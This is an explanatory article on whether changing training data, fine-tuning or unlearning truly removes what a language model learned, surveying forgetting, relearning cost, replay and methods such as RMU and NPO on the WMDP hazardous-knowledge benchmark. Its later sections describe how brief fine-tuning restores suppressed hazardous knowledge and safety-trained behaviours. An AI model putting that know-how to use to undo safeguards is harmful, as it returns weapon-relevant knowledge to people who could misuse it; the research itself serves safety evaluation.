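# Can what an AI model has learned be undone by changing its training data?

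## Two ways to change a model by changing its data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns its abilities from training data, which consists of books, web pages, computer code and, later in training, examples that its developer writes or collects. Because the abilities come from this data, people who want to remove one tend to try changing the data. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make an already trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace interest in it to around 2016, when experts and policymakers hoped it would honour the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law; interest in using it for copyright and safety came later.

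These hopes rest on the inference that because data gave the model an ability, changing the data should remove it. This inference treats two different claims as one. The counterfactual claim is that if the developer had trained a model from scratch on other data, it would have had other abilities. The sequential claim is that if the developer keeps training an existing model on new data, the model will lose the old ability. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and understanding why requires a rough idea of what training does.

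### What training does to a model

A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Modern language models have billions of weights. The model converts text into numbers, uses the weights to transform those numbers layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Training adjusts the weights to make those probabilities better. The loss measures how bad they are: for each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. For every weight w the computer works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss L would rise if w rose slightly, and then moves w a little the other way:

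w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this gradient step many thousands of times on fresh examples.

Each gradient step changes only the weights that affect the loss on the current examples. Once that loss is close to zero, the gradients are too, so the weights nearly stop changing. Nothing in this procedure removes structure the model learned earlier if that structure doesn't affect the loss on the current examples.

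Developers train models in stages. The longest is pretraining, which runs over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through imitation of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Anyone who can update a model's weights can fine-tune it, including people who download an openly released model.

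LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, write it as h = W₀x + BAx. W₀ is the table of original weights in one layer, x is the layer's input, h is its output, and B and A are two thin tables of new weights whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. As long as the developer stores B and A separately, deleting them restores the original model exactly, so a new behaviour stored entirely in B and A has not erased what the original model learned.

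### One skill, two histories

Suppose a developer trains a small model on a library that includes a thousand pages that teach and use Morse code. The finished model can decode any Morse message, but the developer then decides that it should not be able to.

One option is to discard the model, remove the thousand pages from the training data, and train a new model on the rest. Nothing in the remaining text links three dots to the letter S, so the new model cannot decode Morse and the counterfactual claim holds.

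The other option is to keep the model and fine-tune it on a few hundred examples in which every Morse message receives the reply "I cannot read this". The model soon gives that reply every time. Decoding relies on thirty-six associations between codes and characters, spread over many weights, but the fixed reply needs only one new association, from "the input is dots and dashes" to "I cannot read this". Once that association is strong enough, the loss on the new examples is near zero and the weights almost stop changing, which leaves the code table more or less as it was. If somebody later fine-tunes the model on Morse messages for the letters A to E, the new association weakens and the rest of the alphabet comes back as well. The sequential claim therefore fails for the same skill in the same model. Real networks are not this simple, and whether later training spares the old structure in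 a given case has to be tested by experiment.

jbetker (2023), writing from inside OpenAI, defended the counterfactual claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. The post argued that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", because large enough models of different designs converged on the same outputs when trained for long enough on the same data. This is an informal observation without measurements, and the post does not address what happens when a model is trained on a second dataset after the first.

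In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that capabilities "directly distill their training corpora", but that removing one from a base model that already has it is "extremely hard". Their main experiments test what a model learns when medical text is kept out of pretraining. For the claim about removal, Rathi and Radford rely mainly on earlier studies of unlearning.

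Even the counterfactual claim is too strong, because other data can teach part of what the missing data would have taught. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games without checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer at once. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on checks. But they had not learned that a check must be answered. A related model, which read games with checks but was not trained to predict the replies, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about copyright, noting that a model trained without any protected images of Spiderman may still draw something that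 looks like him.

The sequential claim faces a different difficulty, because the order of training also affects the model. Unlearning researchers usually try to make the treated model behave like the counterfactual model, one retrained without the unwanted data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, point out that this target assumes behaviour depends only on which data a model saw. They fine-tuned models of 1 billion to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, changing only the position of one dataset, a set of safety refusals. They then applied identical unlearning procedures to the refusals. The outcomes diverged within a few steps, and the damage to accuracy on a test of school mathematics varied by more than 20% across orders. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent (gradient steps run in reverse, to raise the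 loss on unwanted examples) cut the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9 when the refusals had come first in training and by 0.18 when they had come last.

Yu and colleagues also prove why this happens for a simple linear model. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the weights of two models that saw the same data in different orders, then after t steps of gradient ascent the difference is (I + M)ᵗΔ₀, where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the unwanted examples and the step size. Each step multiplies the difference by a factor greater than one along the directions those examples span. The gap between the models' predictions therefore grows exponentially, and a procedure that ignores the order in which each model saw the data cannot bring both to the same target. The proof covers only methods that train on the unwanted examples alone, not those that also train on the data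 to be kept.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The developer in the Morse example meant to remove a capability, but fine-tuning on "I cannot read this" changed a disposition and left the capability in place. A capability is something a model can do when someone gets it to try, such as answering hard questions in virology. A disposition is what a model tends to do by default, such as refusing those questions, flattering the user or obeying a hidden trigger phrase.

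Dispositions and capabilities require different tests. Testers can measure a disposition by asking the model ordinary questions and counting its answers. A poor score on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because it may be able to do the task and still not do it. Testers therefore have to try hard to elicit the capability, by fine-tuning the model if necessary.

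Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only makes them usable. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, take a similar view of safety training: it discourages a model from using an unwanted capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact. If they are right, brief later training should easily change many dispositions while the underlying capabilities persist. This is a hypothesis, though, and not part of the definitions. Pretraining can also instil dispositions, and a disposition is not necessarily easy to change.

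Whether a skill should survive fine-tuning depends on the skill. A developer who fine-tunes a model to be more polite wants it to stay good at arithmetic, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes regular fine-tuning as a way for models to accumulate capabilities over successive rounds of training without the expense of starting again. But fine-tuning can also erase old skills. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats this loss as a central problem and finds that mixing pretraining data back in greatly reduces it. If the skill is designing a pathogen, however, its survival is a problem. A gradient step reflects which skills the developer wants to keep only to the extent that the training examples do.

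### Suppression, removal and the cost of relearning

When a behaviour disappears, there are two possibilities. Under suppression the behaviour no longer shows, but the internal structure behind it remains. Under removal the structure is gone, and the model relearns the capability no faster than a model that never had it. (Bogen and colleagues use the words another way, with "removal" for taking out the influence of training data and "suppression" for limiting what a model outputs.)

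Questioning a model does not show whether it never learned a fact or was trained to stop stating it. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving some of the answers. Kaleem froze the lower layers during this second stage to ensure that the facts remained in the models. Other copies never saw those facts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the models' answers distinguished the suppressed copies from the never-taught ones at 0.51 to 0.58. Relearning distinguished them better. After fine-tuning on half of the people whose birth cities had been suppressed, the copies' improvement on the other half separated the two groups at 0.65 to 0.80.

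Looking inside a model is not a reliable substitute for testing how quickly it relearns. Kaleem also tried probes, simple classifiers meant to detect a fact in a model's internal activity, on models treated with standard unlearning methods. In several of these models, the probes detected no more than in a model never taught the facts, yet the treated models relearned the facts much faster than the untaught model learned them.

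Hence the usefulness of relearning cost: the number of steps or tokens, or the amount of computation, that further training needs to bring a lost capability back to a stated level. On its own the number means little, since sixty steps might be fast or slow for the skill in question. The natural yardstick is a never-trained model, one of the same size and general training that never had the data to be forgotten; papers often call it the oracle. Dividing one cost by the other gives a ratio:

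R = relearning cost of the treated model ÷ learning cost of the never-trained model

A ratio near 1 indicates removal, and a ratio far below 1 indicates suppression. In the Morse case, where both the model and the numbers are invented, suppose the stated level is 90% of messages decoded correctly. If the never-trained model reaches that level after 2,000 steps and the fine-tuned model after 60, then R = 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03, which clearly indicates suppression. If the model needed 1,900 steps after a harsher treatment, R would be 0.95, close to removal. If it needed 600 steps, R would be 0.3, which suggests that part of the structure survived.

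Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) introduced this ratio for image classifiers as the Anamnesis Index in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. One of their methods brought accuracy on a forgotten class to zero in two image collections, but the ratio was 0.81 in one and 0.37 in the other, a difference the accuracy scores did not show. Chundawat and colleagues interpret values far above 1 as a sign that the treatment has changed the weights so heavily that the tampering is detectable.

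Measured ratios vary widely. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned the replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn them as models that had learned the skill and then lost it, which puts R between 0.05 and 0.2. The saving was much smaller in *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which trained speech-recognition models on German and then switched them abruptly to French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the German decoder scored on shuffled input. But the models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, a ratio of about 0.86, so by this measure they had lost most but not all of their German. They also had an advantage of 12.8% over models switched from English to French, so the benefit did not come only from having learned another language before.

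Most of the ratio's weak points lie in its denominator. Chundawat and colleagues obtained values above 200 in two cases because the comparison model reached the target almost at once. The training recipe also matters. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) estimates that relearning a fact takes about 18% less training than learning a new one, but notes that this percentage is not a fixed property of the model or the facts.

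More important for anyone worried about misuse, the standard set by the never-trained model depends on how capable that model is otherwise. Marosi and Antal found that the better a chess model was at the rest of the game, the less data it needed to learn the withheld skill. Their most advanced never-trained models needed under 1% of the tokens that a model starting from random weights would need, or 3–7.5% counting a short warm-up. A treated model can therefore score a perfect 1, with every trace of the old skill gone, and still relearn the skill from little data.

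## Skills taught to small models and then trained over

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts for the number one (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) and then trained it on the facts for two. The network lost the first set as it learned the second. They called the effect catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The result seems to support the sequential claim, because new training made the network lose an old skill.

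A network that has forgotten a task often relearns it faster than a new network learns it, as Marosi and Antal's chess models and Plantinga and colleagues' speech models did. Part of the old skill evidently survives in the weights, though how much varies widely. To see what survives, researchers need models simple enough to analyze in detail.

### A thin wrapper over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used two kinds of small transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They built the first kind with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into a model's weights, so they knew exactly how the model did its task. The second kind learned its tasks through ordinary training on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned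 to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string and was then fine-tuned to count "b" instead.

The fine-tuning data contained a deliberate shortcut. In some or all of the strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting "b", from 0.1% to 30%. Models with very little practice at counting "b" tended to take the shortcut, and gave good answers only on test strings where it held. Their accuracy at counting "a" fell quickly during fine-tuning, so judging by their answers alone, they appeared to have forgotten how to do it.

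The fine-tuned models still contained the old skill of counting "a"s. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons (the model's processing units) whose deletion most improved this counting. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill, while accuracy on the new task dropped. In most of the fine-tuned models, probes could also still read the number of "a"s from the internal activity. In the Tracr models, the researchers could even see which letters the model used to answer, and after fine-tuning at the low rate these were still the "a"s.

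Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If the original model computes f(x), the number of "a"s in a string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g adds one. Fine-tuning added g without changing f, so deleting the few neurons that implement g makes the model output f(x) again.

They also tested how fast the skill came back under further training, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models with more pretraining practice at "b" were counting "a" well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. The comparison model, which had learned to count only "b" before it trained on "a", needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. For the low-practice models, the relearning ratio R is therefore roughly 3,000 ÷ 4,500, or 0.67, which on its own would suggest that most of the skill had gone. Yet deleting a handful of neurons restored the skill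 in these same models. Relearning time can evidently overstate how much fine-tuning has removed, since gradient steps may be slow to undo a small change.

A further experiment used language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and were then fine-tuned to stop writing twists. Under one of three fine-tuning recipes, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the model that had learned twists earlier and 31% for the comparison model. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps they were 75% and 81%, so the comparison model had caught up. The percentages are noisy (under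 another recipe the share went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%), but all the models that had learned twists earlier were ahead of the comparison model at 30 steps.

Jain and colleagues point to two other studies from the same period, by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, that also found fine-tuning unlikely to alter a model's underlying capabilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a behaviour added by earlier fine-tuning while leaving the model's capabilities intact. One would expect this if the behaviour were a wrapper around those capabilities.

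The clearest limit on the wrapper result is the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, which is common practice. At the higher rate, probes recovered the old count less well from models that had little training with "b". In the Tracr models, the higher rate also changed which letters the model used, but only when the data contained no shortcut. Larger steps can therefore change the old computation itself.

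The choice of task matters too. Counting "a" was useful for the new task, at least while the shortcut worked, so adding a wrapper was the easiest way to reduce the loss. With other pairs of tasks, the new task may need the same weights for a different purpose, and training would then have to overwrite them. This may be why Plantinga and colleagues' speech models kept so little of their German after training on French, although their experiment did not test this.

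### Teaching a skill so that it lasts

Fine-tuned models often lose skills that their developers wanted to keep. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to imitate answers in a new domain lowered their scores for general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by 33.2 percentage points on average. These scores come from ordinary tests, which don't distinguish between skills that are gone and skills that are only suppressed, though the result is much the same for somebody using the model.

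Most remedies change the later training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, instead changed how the model learned the skill. In their experiments, a developer pretrains a model on C4, a large collection of web text, then post-trains it on a smaller specialised dataset to teach it the target skill. A user then fine-tunes it on something else. In the most closely studied case, the specialised data is text about music and the user's data is text about chemistry. Other versions use instruction following as the target skill or as the user's task.

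The smaller model has 135 million weights and was pretrained on about 10 billion tokens; the larger has 1 billion weights and was pretrained on about 20 billion. The specialised dataset holds up to 300 million tokens. Feng and colleagues moved a fraction λ of this dataset into pretraining, from none (λ = 0) to one complete pass (λ = 1). A complete pass makes up only about 3% of the smaller model's pretraining data and 1.5% of the larger one's.

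In the first experiment, every model then went through post-training on music until its loss on held-out music text stopped improving. At that point, λ made almost no difference to the loss. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had lower loss on music. A developer who tested the models just before release could not have told which would keep the skill.

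The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which might have explained the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving music data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training, because less data remained for that stage. But the model was still better at music after the chemistry training, so the timing of the data matters as well as the amount.

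Feng and colleagues tried many settings for both later stages and compared the best trade-offs between old-skill loss and new-task loss. Early exposure improved these trade-offs in all four versions of the pipeline at 135 million weights. At 1 billion weights, it improved them when the specialised data was music or Tulu-3, a recent mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and conversation. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably help the model retain the instruction skill, though it did help the model keep its general knowledge of web text.

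A related effect appears in a larger model, OLMo-2-7B. It is an open model with 7 billion weights, published in both base and instruction-trained versions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of the instruction examples it had trained on. Among examples that the instruction-trained version handled equally well, it forgot those more familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the less familiar ones. This is a correlation, because nobody varied OLMo's pretraining data, but it fits the controlled experiments.

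Other studies also found benefits from introducing such data during pretraining. *Mix Early, Forget Less* found better retention when relevant data made up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety training held up better against adversarial use when it began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect by analysing a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to treat mathematically. Each training step changes a feature's strength in proportion to its current value, so a feature that starts post-training at zero stays at zero. Suppose some features are useful only for music. Pretraining on web text alone never develops them, so post-training has to reduce the loss on music by adjusting features that other text also uses, and later training on chemistry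 moves those features away from their adjusted values. If pretraining includes music text, the music-only features develop. Chemistry text doesn't activate them, so it produces no gradient on them and they survive.

The mechanism is plausible, but the formal proof uses assumptions that contradict each other. Let β be the strength of a music-only feature in the music data and α the share of music in the pretraining mixture. Two of the assumptions together imply that each shared feature that differs between tasks has a strength above 2β in the music data, and so above 2αβ in the mixture. Another assumption requires its strength in the mixture to be below αβ. No value of α satisfies both conditions, so the experiments are stronger evidence here than the theorem.

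### Old data, learning rates and a model's own answers

A user who downloads a finished model cannot change its pretraining, but can mix some general text into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay a model needs. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, with general text making up 0% to 5% of the mixture. As little as 1% largely prevented the rise in loss on general text. In one run, that was about 600,000 tokens.

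They fitted the loss on general text after fine-tuning with the formula

L(after) = L(before) + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of old data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text (α and β here have nothing to do with Feng and colleagues' quantities). Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay enters the formula as if it made the model larger, by a factor of 1 + Bp.

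The benefit depends heavily on how much the new text differs from the old. For a set of mathematics problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74. Setting p to 0.01 multiplies the effective size of the model by about 92, which divides the middle term by 92^0.74, or about 28. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, B is 287 and α is 0.53, and the same 1% only halves the term. The model's actual size also matters. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers, the smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, and the larger ones lost much less.

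However, a rare skill could disappear without changing the average loss on general text much. Replay protects the skills that the replayed text exercises, whether or not the developer wants to keep them. In Feng and colleagues' 1-billion-weight model, for example, replaying web text during post-training helped preserve general performance but on its own had little effect on how well the music skill survived later fine-tuning.

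Replay can also improve learning of the new task, which is harder to explain if old and new data simply compete for space. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of code, mathematics or instructions. Mixing in the right amount of general text helped the models as much as increasing the number of these tokens by a factor of 1.09 (for code) to 1.87 (for instructions). In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by 2%. The advantage vanished when three quarters of the specialised data had already appeared in pretraining, so replay and early exposure seem to provide some of the same benefit.

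The learning rate has a less consistent effect. Larger steps move the weights further, which should cause more forgetting. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher rates could improve the new task but caused substantial drops in older abilities. Its subtitle claims that supervised fine-tuning "Forgets Far Less than You Think", and it recommends choosing settings for retention as well as for performance on the new task. It also found that settings that harmed one older ability more tended to harm the others more too. That suggests a shared cause, such as a general change in how the model answers, more than the separate erasure of each skill.

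But a lower learning rate can sometimes do more damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on worked reasoning for one pass through the data. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates, and to 40.5% at the lower, which was a fifth as large. At the lower rate, its score on a test of academic knowledge also fell, to 58.6%, but a second pass raised it to 69.4%, above where it had started, so that loss was a temporary effect of unfinished training. Instruction following was still at only 41.6% after the second pass.

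How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that a person or another model wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights. The new tasks were mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

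Their explanation is that many different ways of answering can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions q and p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / p(y))

summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. At first it answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" alike, so it can drop the "9" and scale the others up to 75% and 25%, at a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised examples that always give "8" as the answer lead to an equally perfect score, at a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

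Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of this digit task on a small network that had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. The divergence from the original model, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models the figure was 71%. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide, at 34% to 58% in the small network, which is a warning against treating a large change in weights as proof that a skill has gone. (Their proof that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution uses KL(new‖old), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new). In the digit task the first predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.)

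Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in that it pushes the model away from wrong answers. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning preserved general abilities, while supervised fine-tuning cut the score on a difficult academic test from 47.5% to 30.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues say that study attributes the difference to learning from wrong answers. They tested this explanation by separating the effect of wrong answers from the effect of training on the model's own answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning did. Training on answers from other sources, with wrong ones included as negative examples, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation.

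So a model need not forget much during supervised fine-tuning if the examples are close to what it would have written. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the labels with the smallest possible divergence, and a model trained on them forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons* reports supporting evidence from language models, where training on a different model's outputs can damage capabilities, and mixing in harmless outputs from the model being trained recovers most of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger divergence disrupts old skills, and they did not test the rule on the largest models.

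### A habit that fine-tuning does not shift

Fine-tuning can also fail to remove even a trivial behavior that the user doesn't want. TinyGSM is a collection of arithmetic word problems, each paired with a short Python program that solves it. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of these examples, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, writes correct programs. But it begins each one with a docstring, a block of descriptive text inside the program, which repeats the whole question and wastes tokens. Gemma-2B still writes the docstrings when every docstring is deleted from the examples and the original model is fine-tuned again, with the learning rate chosen in the standard way, by the lowest loss on held-out examples.

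The habit presumably comes from earlier training, where programs with docstrings are common. The standard practice of choosing settings by their loss may help it survive, because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a program and only one or two of them determine whether a docstring opens. If the fine-tuned model still gives a docstring a 60% chance where one could begin, the correct next token has at most a 40% chance, and so a loss of at least 0.92. In a program of 100 tokens, a loss of 0.92 on one token adds less than 0.01 to the average. A slightly better fit elsewhere in the program can outweigh that, even though more than half of the programs the model writes will contain an unwanted docstring.

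Other training settings can remove the habit from Gemma-2B, but they do not give the lowest loss. This informal demonstration used one small model with little tuning, so it does not establish how common such habits are. It does give a practical reason to count docstrings when choosing the settings, since they may barely affect the loss.

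## Removing hazardous knowledge after training, and how fast it returns

In the experiments described so far, models lost old skills as a side effect of learning something new. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or skills deliberately. The case for it is strongest when the material could help someone make a weapon, and many researchers working on that problem use the same test.

### What WMDP-Bio measures

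*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, covers the history of biological weapons, research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, the use of viruses to carry genes, rebuilding viruses in the laboratory, and tests of a virus's properties. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

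The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. The writers chose knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, and experts removed any questions they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public set as a proxy.

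The score measures knowledge of facts, but making a weapon takes more than facts, and a model with a high score may be unable to put what it knows together in the right order. Li and colleagues trust a low score more, since a model that lacks the facts probably cannot help an attacker. But a model can also score low because its knowledge is suppressed, with the facts still in its weights.

The benchmark remains in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method by measuring accuracy on WMDP, and compares the method with RMU, which dates from the benchmark's first year.

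### Three ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) all start from a forget set, the text whose content the model should lose. For WMDP-Bio, the forget set is the biology papers the questions were drawn from, not the questions themselves. Most versions also use a retain set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, to limit damage to the model's other abilities. The methods differ mainly in the loss they apply to the forget set.

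Gradient ascent, the reversed training that Yu and colleagues applied to refusals, makes each passage in the forget set less likely step by step. If π_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a passage x, the quantity it minimises is

L(GA) = E[log π_θ(x)]

where E stands for the average over the forget set. The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. It is −4.6 for a probability of 1% and −9.2 for 0.01%, and it keeps falling from there. Training therefore never reaches a point where the loss is low enough, and it goes on pushing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, warns that methods which change the weights in this way risk catastrophic damage to general ability. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set: L(GD) = −L(forget) + α · L(retain), where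 both terms on the right are ordinary losses and α sets the weight of the second.

NPO gives gradient ascent a natural stopping point. It treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers and compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are π_ref:

L(NPO) = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how soon the method's updates shrink. If r stands for the ratio π_θ(x)/π_ref(x), the loss simplifies to (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], and each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If β is 1 and a passage has become a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, r is 0.01 and the multiplier is about 0.02. NPO then barely changes the weights in response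 to that passage, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength.

RMU works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. While the model reads a token t, the activity in a given layer is a long list of numbers, the vector h(t). Before training begins, the developer draws a random direction u and picks a scale c. On the forget set, the loss is the squared distance between the activity and this fixed, meaningless target:

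L(forget) = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

with the sum running over the tokens of a passage. On the retain set, the loss is the squared distance between the activity and what it was in the original model. Training alternates between the two aims, or adds them together, so that hazardous text produces noise in the chosen layer and ordinary text produces the same activity as before. The later layers, which turn this activity into an answer, then have nothing useful to work with when the subject is hazardous.

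Li and colleagues tested an early form of RMU, which they called CUT. They built its target, rather than choosing it at random, from the difference between the model's activity when told it was a novice at a subject and its activity when told it was an expert. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the best of three older methods lowered it to 45.2%. With CUT, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also removed much of the model's harmless knowledge of introductory virology.

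Li and colleagues then checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden. Probes trained on the model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing, and they took this as a sign that CUT did more than mask the information. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would draw one hazardous answer out of a larger model. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original version, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

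### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

The relearning ratio R, the measure of removal introduced earlier, requires a model that was never trained on the hazardous text. For a large language model, that would mean repeating pretraining without that text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to test removal without such a model. They divided the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing those in T would not help anyone guess those in V. They applied unlearning to both groups, fine-tuned the model on T, and then tested it on V.

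One of their examples is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose that fact is in V, and T contains the dates of other events. Studying the other dates won't reveal whether the right answer is 1948 or 1949, so if unlearning had removed the fact, the model would still have to guess after fine-tuning on T. If it answers correctly, the answer must have been in its weights all along, and fine-tuning only removed whatever kept the model from giving it. Deeb and Roger state the condition for removal as I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, treated as something that could have turned out otherwise, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, even a complete inspection of the weights would give no clue to the answer.

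Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at strengths that cost no more than 5% of general accuracy. To express the result they used a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

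For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Deeb and Roger also retrained a Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. They note that probes find little in RMU models either, so probes evidently miss information still in the weights.

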